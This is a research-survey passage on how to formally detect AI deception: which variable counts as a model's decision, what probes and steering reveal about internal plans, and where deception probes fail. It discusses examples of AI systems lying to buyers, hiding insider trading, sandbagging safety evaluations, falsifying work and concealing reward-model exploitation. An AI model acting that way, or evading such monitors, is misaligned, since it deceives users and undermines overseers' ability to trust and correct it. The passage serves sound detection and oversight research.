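Sahbane and colleagues' program for detecting deception labels a whole policy as deceptive or non-deceptive. It checks the conditions for deception one setting at a time. As soon as it finds a setting where all of them hold, it labels the policy deceptive and stops. It labels the policy non-deceptive only if it finds no such setting.

This check is meant to control training, which starts from a policy known to be safe and moves to a better-scoring one only if the new policy passes. In one test game, a signaller knows which of three numbers is correct and a target bets on one. The signaller normally gains from a correct bet, but with probability 0.1 it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. The best unrestricted policy tells the truth nine times in ten and misleads the target the rest of the time. With the check, training settled on the policy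 that always tells the truth.

The car-selling assistant fails the check in the same way. The setting with a sound car passes because the buyer's belief is true, but with a faulty car all the conditions for deception hold relative to the honest policy, so the program returns "deceptive". On average, nine in ten episodes contain no false statement, but the verdict would be the same at 999 in 1,000.

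This strictness makes sense for a developer about to deploy a policy in a million conversations, since a rare lie will then occur many times. It is less useful for comparing policies, because an assistant that lies about every faulty car gets the same label as one that lies about a single unusual fault. To distinguish them, a developer could have the program run through all the settings and add up the probabilities of the deceptive ones, which gives 0.1 for the original assistant.

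The rule also treats random slips as intentional. Suppose the assistant reports faults honestly, except that its sampling routine emits "sound" for one faulty car in a hundred. These slips occur in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of episodes. The assistant's expected utility is 0.901, against 0.9 for a perfectly honest one. Guaranteeing the sale only in the slip setting would raise the honest assistant's expected utility to 0.901, so the inequality counts the sale as intentionally caused and the policy fails the check. The assistant would pass the behavioural test if the slips stayed equally common when they earned nothing. The behavioural test is the better guide for systems that sample their words at random.

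Rare failures are also hard to find. Sahbane and colleagues suggest random sampling for problems with too many settings to check. If a failure occurs in one episode in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 episodes would miss it about 37% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 episodes. A sample with no deceptive settings therefore does not prove that the policy is honest, though a single deceptive setting is enough to show that it is not.

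### What the verdict means for one episode

A buyer who got a sound car from the assistant was not deceived, even if the assistant's policy is labelled deceptive. Similarly, a witness who would have lied in other circumstances may still have told the truth.

The label does reflect how much the buyer could learn from the message. The assistant would have said "sound" whatever the car's condition, so its assurance, though true, was no evidence of that condition. The same message from an honest assistant would have ruled out a fault. Given only that the assistant said "sound", the chance that this episode was deceptive is 0.1, the proportion of faulty cars.

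Assigning responsibility for a particular harm therefore requires the facts of the episode, such as the car's condition and what the buyer did, as well as the policy's label. The label would be especially uninformative for the models in *The Point of No Return* (2026), whose dataset contains 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive runs from each model. If one deceptive run were enough to condemn a policy, all of these models would receive the same label, even though half of their runs in the dataset are honest.

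### When the best policy and the best act differ

In Newcomb's problem, choosing a policy and choosing an act lead to different answers. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this with the same kind of mechanisms as the mouse example. If you intervene on the act, the contents of the closed box stay fixed, and taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. If you intervene on the policy, the prediction changes too, because it depends on the policy. Taking one box then earns $990,000 on average, and taking both earns $11,000.

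Something similar happens in the car sale if buyers know the assistant's policy. Suppose that 60% of the cars are faulty. A buyer who trusts the assistant will buy after hearing "sound", so saying "sound" about a faulty car earns the assistant 1 and admitting the fault earns 0. But if the assistant always says "sound", informed buyers ignore it and decline, because most of the cars are faulty, and the assistant earns nothing. An honest policy earns 0.4 on average. A modeller who evaluates single messages would therefore conclude that the assistant has reason to lie to a trusting buyer, while one who evaluates policies would conclude that it has reason to be honest.

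## The view that the decision lies in the network's activations

The policy determines what the assistant would say in every episode. In each episode, the network computes thousands of activations before it produces the message that the buyer reads. If one of these activations already determines whether the assistant will admit that a car is faulty, a modeller can treat that activation as the decision and the message as its result.

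One reason to look for the decision in the activations is that the same words can come from different computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, produced the numbers in its written working. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64 and wrote 0.8. When it needed a cosine that it could not compute and the user had suggested a final answer, it worked backwards from that answer to a step that would lead there, and again wrote 0.8. An assessor who reads only "0.8" cannot tell whether the model computed the value it needed or chose a number to fit the user's answer.

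Researchers can also test claims about activations by experiment. They can *patch* an activation, replacing it with the one the network computed for a different text, or *steer* the network by adding a vector to an activation. If the output changes in the expected way, the activation is a cause of that output.

The view matters most when a model reasons without writing the reasoning down. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model wrote "Austin" without mentioning Texas, but it had represented Texas internally as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model wrote "Sacramento". A choice made this way might not appear in the text until the model acts on it.

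### A rhyme chosen before the line is written

The best-known evidence for an internal choice comes from an experiment with poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model chose "rabbit" before it began the line or only when it reached the end.

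To find out, they built a partial substitute for the network out of 30 million *features*, internal units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

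The researchers then intervened on the original network. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Injecting a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", could also make the line end in that word, but only if they injected it at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" succeeded 70% of the time, and the model usually wrote a sentence that suited the word.

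These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so the activations there may have represented candidate words rather than a final choice.

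In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found similar effects with a simpler method in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference as a steering vector. When they added this vector at a single position, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme also changed, so that "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

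They found the same pattern in answers to questions. Steering a model towards a noun that begins with a consonant made it write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. In both tasks, one internal state influenced a later word and the words leading up to it.

### Information that the network holds but may not use

Other studies read internal states without changing them. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on activations that models computed from the prompt alone. The probes predicted features of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story and the answer the model would choose after explaining itself. They did better than chance in all six tasks, and also on prompts from a different dataset. Their accuracy fell in the middle of a response and rose again towards the end.

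Dong and colleagues call this planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a predictable output isn't necessarily planned. A probe could predict the future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, but that model has nothing to plan. Similarly, a probe might predict the number of reasoning steps by detecting how hard the problem is.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore require that an internal representation cause the model to write both a particular later word and earlier words that prepare for it. They found such representations in short phrases. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model activated features for "accountant", which led it to write "an". On rhyming couplets, however, even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead.

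*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) directly compares evidence from probing and patching in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. Patching in the activation from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models encoded the rhyme at the line break but did not rely on it there.

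In those two models, patching worked only at the last word of the first line, which is weak evidence of a decision. Replacing the activations for "fright" with those for another word may have the same effect as changing the word in the input, which would also make the network rhyme with the new word. In the terms of a causal influence model, the experimenter would have changed an observation.

The same doubt applies to the line break in Gemma-3-27B, since Ma and Rui traced the effect to five components that copy rhyme information from the last word. The "rabbit" features are better evidence because "rabbit" does not appear in the prompt.

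### Actions settled before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models' choice between calling an outside tool and answering directly. They trained probes to predict this choice from activations just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, and scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 for every combination of the two models and two benchmarks they tested.

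They then steered the models along the direction that separated the two choices. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and which choice they steered toward. Steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play the song. When steered, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

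Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found the same for yes-or-no answers in five small models. In a task about spotting anachronisms, their probes predicted the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning, with an AUC of at least 0.988. Steering along the probe's direction reversed answers more often than steering in random directions. It also changed the reasoning. For example, a steered model justified a wrong answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

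The early state did not make the answer final, though. When Cox and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning on the anachronism task with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Text that comes after the supposed decision can therefore change it, as the sentences inserted into the grid-world agent's reasoning did.

The result also depended on the task. In logic puzzles, the AUC before reasoning was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning helped most on these puzzles, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%, so the models seem to have reached much of the answer while writing. A modeller who always places the decision before the first word would therefore be roughly right for the anachronism task but often wrong for the logic puzzles.

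### How a deception probe works

To detect deception in the same way, researchers need activations they can label as deceptive or honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a widely used recipe in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it.

The experimenters feed the model a simple factual statement twice, as if the model had written it, once with instructions to pretend to be an honest person and once with instructions to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five. In a sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal, the recording stops before the claim is complete, so the probe cannot simply learn to tell true statements from false ones.

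They then fit a formula that predicts which instructions the model had received:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is an offset. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one has only two, 0.8 and 0.1, with weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.5. The weighted sum plus the offset is 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1, and the probe gives a probability of deception of about 0.73.

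To test the probe, researchers run it on the model's own replies and combine the results across tokens, usually by averaging. They compare these scores with labels marking which replies were deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. It was not trained on either situation, which is the strongest argument that such probes detect something general.

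Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. This is not intention in the formal sense, because the training label records only what the experimenters told the model to do. The training examples also include no buyer whose decision the model could influence. A probe could learn to detect that a model is following instructions to be dishonest without learning whether the model says false things because of the effect they will have.

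### Where the probes fail

The original recipe performs much worse on other tests. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies and got an average AUC of 0.689. On one set, where prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right, the AUC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rate the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies.

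They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice among the three layers they tried accounted for 2.7%. The best single probe raised the average AUC only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set in hindsight raised it to 0.797. When they trained a probe on examples from the set it would be tested on, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive replies, but the differences varied with the kind of deception.

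A probe can also track something that often accompanies dishonesty rather than dishonesty itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on situations designed to separate the two. In one test, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, and the researchers paired a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square ones. A probe that responds to disobedience instead of falsehood would flag the correct sum. Another test used examples that rewarded wrong answers, which made the wrong answer more likely. In a third, the model played a character who privately held a false belief. All eight probes failed at least one test.

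The same study had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and answer questions in character. Many probes failed to detect the resulting falsehoods, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts and on answers that went against the model's instructions. It passed all three tests, so better training data fixed at least these failures.

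A probe with a high AUC can also have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe for falsified work by AI agents. With the threshold set so that 2% of harmless turns triggered an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. An operator who monitors millions of harmless turns may need an even lower false alarm rate.

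That probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, a second model to which the researchers had fed records of runs by Gemini agents. Detecting falsification this way may be useful for monitoring, but it cannot show where Gemini made a decision. Even a probe that succeeds on a model's own activations doesn't establish where that model made a decision, because those activations also contain a record of everything the model has read and written so far.

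### The adaptation test applied to layers

Another way to look for the decision is to use Kenton and colleagues' test, under which a variable is a decision if the rule that produces it would adapt to a change in the environment. The following argument applies the test to the layers of a network and is not a published result.

The rule that produces an activation is the layer that computes it, including the layer's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a developer freezes every layer except layer 20, changes what earns a reward, and retrains the network. Only layer 20 can adapt, so the test identifies its activations as the decision. If the developer had left layer 35 trainable instead, the test would have identified layer 35's activations.

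In ordinary training, every layer can adapt. For example, a tiny version of the car-selling assistant has two layers. Layer 1 receives 1 for a sound car and −1 for a faulty one, and adds an adjustable offset. Layer 2 adds a second offset to produce a score, and the assistant says "sound" if the score is above 0. With both offsets at 0, the assistant is honest. The developer then starts to reward sales, and training raises the offsets until a faulty car scores 1 and the assistant calls it sound.

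| Layers that training can adjust | Offset in layer 1 | Offset in layer 2 | Score for a sound car | Score for a faulty car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the honest assistant) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last row splits the change evenly because both offsets have the same effect on the score, and standard training methods adjust each number according to its effect. All three trained assistants say that every car is sound. The test marks layer 1 in the first assistant, layer 2 in the second, and both layers in the third.

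In a full-sized network, the test would therefore mark activations in every layer. Since all the layers adapt to the same reward, it would treat these activations as decisions of a single agent. A 500-token reply from an 80-layer network would contain about 40,000 such decisions, and the test does not identify any of them as the point where the agent chose to mislead the buyer. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention covers only one decision, so it could not be applied to them without further work.

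By the same reasoning, even the emitted word may no longer be marked as a decision. If the modeller includes the network's final token scores as variables, the rule that produces each word is the sampling routine, which draws from whatever scores it receives and does not adapt to anything.

A defender of the internal view could instead pick the activation where patching has the largest effect. But that effect measures influence on the output rather than adaptation, and its location may not be stable. In Gemma-3-27B, patching worked at the rhyme word in the early layers and at the line break from around layer 30.

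### Whether "has decided to deceive" is a variable at all

Looking for the decision in activations also assumes that something in the network corresponds to it. Critics object that phrases such as "believes", "wants" and "has decided to deceive" describe a system's behavior as a whole, and that no single variable in the computation has to match them. Sometimes one does, as when researchers found a direction in the activations of language models that largely controls whether the models refuse a request.

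But a decision to deceive could be more complicated. To mislead a buyer strategically, an assistant needs some representation of what the buyer believes, a forecast of what the buyer will do, and a goal that the sale serves. The network might hold these in different places, or hold several overlapping versions of each. The decision might also exist only in how the whole process unfolds. For example, an observer can reasonably say that a chess program knows one move is better than another, even if this knowledge lies in how the program searches through moves rather than in any number it stores.

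Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a four-word phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and asked it to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spelled. The model wrote "BOMB", but they found no internal representation of the whole word beforehand. Separate parts of the network had each promoted some of the letters, and together these made the word likely. A probe for a plan to write "bomb" would probably have detected nothing.

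Defenders reply that reading and changing activations has sometimes worked in practice, and can be useful without a general theory of how beliefs and decisions relate to computations. Lindsey and colleagues provide an example of this too. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the programs that score replies during training, and to conceal this. One feature that represented these biases was active in all 100 of their test conversations. The programs supposedly scored poems higher if they included a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features related to the biases, the probability that the model added such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

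In this case, something like a motive corresponded to identifiable features. However, the main feature was active whatever the user asked, so it reflects a standing disposition of the model rather than a choice made in one conversation.

Probes avoid part of the problem because their designers don't need to know how a network implements deception. They only need labelled examples, but somebody has to decide which examples count as deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues count a falsehood as a lie even when the model has been instructed to play a conspiracy theorist, while Natarajan and colleagues treat flagging harmless role-play as a mistake. Under the formal definition, whether a reply is deceptive depends partly on whether the person reading it ends up with a false belief, which a probe cannot observe in the model's activations.

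## The view that the decision variable is the modeller's choice

There are arguments for treating outputs, policies or activations as the decision. A fourth view is that no variable is inherently the decision. The same variable can be a decision in one causal model and a chance variable in another, and both models can describe the same network accurately.

The adaptation test leads to this view. It marks a variable as a decision if the rule that produces the variable would change when the variable's consequences changed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the test's labels have meaning only relative to the modeller's choice of variables, which they call a *frame*. If the modeller leaves out a real decision, the test labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. If the modeller leaves out a real utility, the test labels that utility's direct causes as utilities.

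### How the labels move

Their example has three variables. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect. The labels depend on which of these a modeller includes:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
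| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. These labels are consistent because leaving out the blueprint changes the thermometer's rule. When a model includes the blueprint, the rule describes how the factory turns a given blueprint into a thermometer. When it doesn't, the rule describes which thermometers get made, and that would change if people measured temperature on a different scale.

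In a neural network, too, the decision variable depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the car-selling assistant includes the network's final scores, the emitted word is a chance variable, because the sampling routine that picks it from those scores does not adapt. If the modeller leaves out the scores and every activation, the rule that produces the word includes the whole network. Training would change this rule if the rewards changed, so the word is the decision variable.

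The utility label also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller omits the assistant's reward and treats the buyer's response as a fixed habit, the purchase is labelled as the utility, as though the assistant valued purchases for their own sake. This change of label matters less for judging intention, because the formal definition of intention includes means as well as ends.

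Whether the model includes the scores can matter greatly for judging deception. Shkolnikov argues that an assessor should look at which answer the scores favour, not which answer the sampling routine draws. Suppose a system traded on inside information. If its scores favour denying this, he calls the preference potentially deceitful. If they favour admitting it but the routine draws the denial, he calls the preference truthful. Someone who holds that the decision variable is the modeller's choice can accept this verdict about the scores and also that the emitted answer was false and misled its reader.

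### The actor and the critic

The choice of frame can lead to a mistake about a system's goal. Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training pushes the actor towards the actions the critic rates highest, and the critic towards accurate predictions.

Kenton and colleagues model one step of such a system. The actor's action *A* leads to a state *S*, which determines the reward *R*. The critic outputs *Q*, a list with one predicted reward for each action. The actor's utility *Y* is the prediction for the action it chose, and the critic's utility is *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

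As an invented example, suppose that going right leads to a reward of 1 and going left to 0. After training, the critic predicts 0 for left and 1 for right, and the actor goes right. If the developer swaps the rewards and retrains both parts, the critic's predictions swap and the actor goes left. But if the developer swaps the rewards and holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps going right and receives 0. The actor responds only to the critic. The critic responds to the rewards, but it does as well by correctly predicting 0 as by correctly predicting 1.

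The adaptation test marks both *A* and *Q* as decisions with separate utilities, so the full graph has two agents. A modeller might instead treat only the critic as an agent and the actor's choice as a chance variable. Under a standard rule, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. The path from *Q* to *W* runs through *Y*, and neither the state nor the reward is on it. The modeller would therefore wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence either of them, when the trained system goes wherever the reward is. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used this apparently reasonable graph to question whether such analyses are reliable.

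A coarser graph that contains only the action, the state and the reward gives the right answer. In this graph, the critic is part of the rule that produces the action. That rule changes when the rewards change, so the test identifies the action as the decision and the reward as the utility. The state lies on the path between them, so the incentive to influence the state reappears.

The critic-only graph is wrong because it labels a variable as chance even though the variable's rule adapts. Missing detail can't be the problem, because the coarse graph leaves out more. A modeller may choose the variables, but the labels then have to follow from how the system behaves.

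*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that the one-agent graph is legitimate, which Kenton and colleagues had not done. Under its standard, a coarse model must predict the same results as the detailed one whenever an experimenter makes corresponding changes in both. The one-agent graph meets this standard, and its single agent chooses the action that is best for the reward.

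They also prove, under certain conditions on the translation between the models, that a coarse variable cannot be an agent whose behaviour responds to its situation if none of the detailed rules behind it responds to changes elsewhere. So if a network's weights are frozen, a modeller cannot turn it into such an agent merely by treating several layers as one variable.

### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues argue more generally that any measurement of agency depends on a frame. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer must make a separate commitment to judge whether a system meets each condition, so a frame includes more than a list of variables.

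The boundary around a person using a stick could include the stick or leave it out. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, and a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not, but Abel and colleagues follow Kenton and colleagues in holding that such judgments depend on which causal variables are used. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot establish a goal. The table applies the four commitments to the car-selling assistant.

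| Commitment | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The trained network | The network and its training process |
| Source of action | The network, if the model omits its scores | The sampling routine, if the model includes them |
| Goal | Selling cars | Saying "sound" |
| Adaptation | Any change in its replies | Only a change in the rule from inputs to replies |

The assistant is plausibly an agent under the first choice in every row. It is not an agent if the boundary is the trained network and adaptation is taken in its narrow sense, because its rule is fixed.

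Abel and colleagues argue informally and leave a precise definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to future work. For the source of action, they claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give different answers, so other systems could get the same answer in every plausible frame. They also call the commitments arbitrary, but a measurement can require a choice even when some choices are better than others.

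### Whether agency becomes a matter of perspective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency depend on the observer's perspective, so that researchers could no longer discover it as an objective feature of the system. The objection matters in practice for judging deception, because a developer could try to escape an unwelcome verdict by redrawing the graph, just as using the critic-only graph would lead to the conclusion that a system is not trying to influence its reward.

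Their alternative classifies systems by how they process information. The simplest systems react to each input without memory. Others have memory but combine inputs according to fixed rules. In the highest class, the rules change through the system's own activity. Kagan and colleagues propose that a system must belong to this class to be an agent, but that belonging to it is not sufficient.

It is unclear whether this avoids the need for a frame. A deployed language model's stored weights don't change, which suggests that its rules are fixed. But the network recomputes how strongly to combine tokens from everything written so far, including its own output. The model's class therefore depends on whether an observer counts those strengths as part of the rules. Kagan and colleagues themselves note that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy.

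#### Ranking frames by prediction

One reply to the objection is that some frames predict a system's behaviour better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing a frame on this basis, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical score. A modeller picks a candidate decision variable and a candidate goal, then predicts how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of competence from random to perfect. The score is how much better the best-fitting prediction does than a uniformly random guess.

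In their example, a mouse sees whether cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score compares the average logarithm of the probabilities given to what the mouse does:

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

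The same calculation can compare two places for the decision. Suppose an activation in the car-selling assistant has two possible values. One makes the assistant say "sound" nine times in ten, and the other makes it say "faulty" nine times in ten. Training has fixed the activation at the first value, and buyers buy only if the assistant says "sound". With the sale as the goal, treating the activation as the decision scores 0.69. Treating the emitted word as the decision scores 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37, because the word is sometimes "faulty". If the system always emitted the more probable word, both frames would score 0.69 and the measure would not distinguish them.

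The measure's maximum score also rises with the number of decisions in a frame, so 20 two-way choices can score up to 13.9. A frame that treats every token as a decision could therefore outscore one that treats the whole message as a single decision merely because it has more decisions.

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country voted on how much to pollute. They tested a frame that treats each country as a single agent by changing citizens' preferences and using the frame to predict the new pollution levels. Compared with always predicting the original levels, the frame cut the error by 95.0% when the voting rule charged citizens for the effect of their votes on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. It increased the error by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

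The modellers used the same frame each time, and its success depended on the voting rule. How well a frame predicts therefore depends on the system as well as the observer. Requiring a frame to predict also rules out empty goals. Jørgensen and colleagues note that any variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant, but treating it this way predicts nothing.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, so goal-directedness is not objectively measurable. A mouse that approaches cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same movements in a simple grid. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for it. An experimenter could separate some of these goals by offering other food,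 but finer distinctions always remain. This is a good reason to distrust a claim to have found *the* goal of a system, but a weaker objection to comparing two stated goals that make different predictions.

#### Truth within a stated frame

A verdict that depends on a frame can still be true or false. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) make this point about causes in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. The choice of variables is partly subjective, but once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of changing them.

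In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both throws are causes in a model that contains only the throws and the broken bottle, but only Suzy's is a cause if the model also records whose rock hit the bottle. The smaller model is defective for this purpose because it doesn't distinguish this case from one in which both rocks hit at once. Similarly, a model of a chatbot that contains only the answer it outputs doesn't distinguish a lie the chatbot favoured from one drawn by chance.

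Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether a verdict stays the same as a modeller adds variables. If it eventually settles, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled, but if it keeps switching, a lawyer could fairly attack any one of the models. An assessor who calls an assistant deceptive could run the same check by adding the token scores or a further decision by the buyer as variables.

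### Which variables a modeller may choose

People who hold this view accept limits on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues say it must be clear how to measure each variable and the rule that produces it, and how to set each of them to a chosen value. A variable's values must also cover every possibility without overlapping, so a model of the assistant's messages needs a third value if the assistant sometimes says "I don't know".

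Different variables must also be *logically independent*, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another by definition. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a model with one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly. The model allows an intervention that makes her say it loudly without saying it, which is impossible.

Outputs meet these requirements most easily, because an experimenter can record a message and replace it with another. The main mistake to avoid is including a message and its individual tokens as separate variables, since no one can set the message to "sound" while setting its only word to "faulty".

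Policies are harder to measure and set. An assessor has to observe many episodes to estimate a policy, and infinitely many to determine it exactly. Setting a policy means changing how the agent behaves in every episode, usually by retraining. A modeller must also distinguish the policy from the record of what the agent says. An experimenter can override one message without changing the policy, but if "always says 'sound'" describes the record, it rules out a message of "faulty" by definition.

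When the rule that sets a variable is unclear, the verdict on an agent's incentives can change even though the graph looks the same. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, a design meant to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. If the developers train the predictor on users' past clicks, the recommender still adapts to how its recommendations change users. The original graph did not show where the predictions came from.

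Anyone with access to a network can easily record and overwrite its activations, but it is harder to say what they represent. To locate a variable such as "has decided to say sound", a modeller needs a way to translate thousands of numbers into a yes or a no, and a way to change the numbers so that the answer changes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments on two tasks, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. A modeller free to use any translation could therefore "find" a decision to deceive in a network that has learned nothing.

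One remedy is to allow only linear translations, which take a weighted sum of the activations, as a deception probe does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The restriction is reasonable for language models, but it is an assumption. A modeller who puts the decision in the activations has to state the translation as well as the layer and position, because a different translation could produce a different variable from the same activations.

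## What the agent observes before it decides

Choosing the decision variable also determines the observation variables, because an agent can observe only what comes before its decision. If the decision is the whole message, as in Ward and colleagues' model of a chat, the assistant observes the prompt. If each token is a decision, the assistant also observes every token it has already written. If the opening sentence of a reply contains a false claim, then by the 150th token the assistant observes that claim just as it observes the user's question.

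If the decision is an activation, the agent observes everything upstream of it in the network. Each layer reads only the output of the layer below, so a decision at layer 30 can use what layer 20 computed while the network was producing the previous word, but a decision at layer 5 can use it only if the word itself reveals it.

An agent may fail to use information that lies upstream of its decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes three moves where a grid-world agent walked into a wall, even though it correctly said the way was blocked when asked separately. Across 3,194 moves, the agent lost 43% less value from acting against its own decoded beliefs when it was allowed to reason in writing, even though those beliefs became less precise. An arrow into a decision means only that the agent's policy could depend on the variable. A modeller who draws the arrow treats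 the honest policy as available, which may overestimate the agent's options if the network holds the information but cannot act on it.

### The line between agent and environment

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this problem the choice of the agent-environment boundary. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a program that plays a video game. The game produces a high-resolution screen image, a pre-processing step shrinks it, and a neural network reads the smaller image and chooses a move. A modeller can say that the agent begins at the screen, after the pre-processing, or further inside the network. This choice doesn't change how the program plays, but it can change what the best possible play is, because an agent that sees the full screen may be able to tell apart situations that look identical in the smaller image.

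Jiang shows the consequences with a tiny example. Two situations, A and B, occur equally often. There is only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and the only prediction available to the learner is 0.5 in both. A standard theorem guarantees that the learner's average reward will be at least

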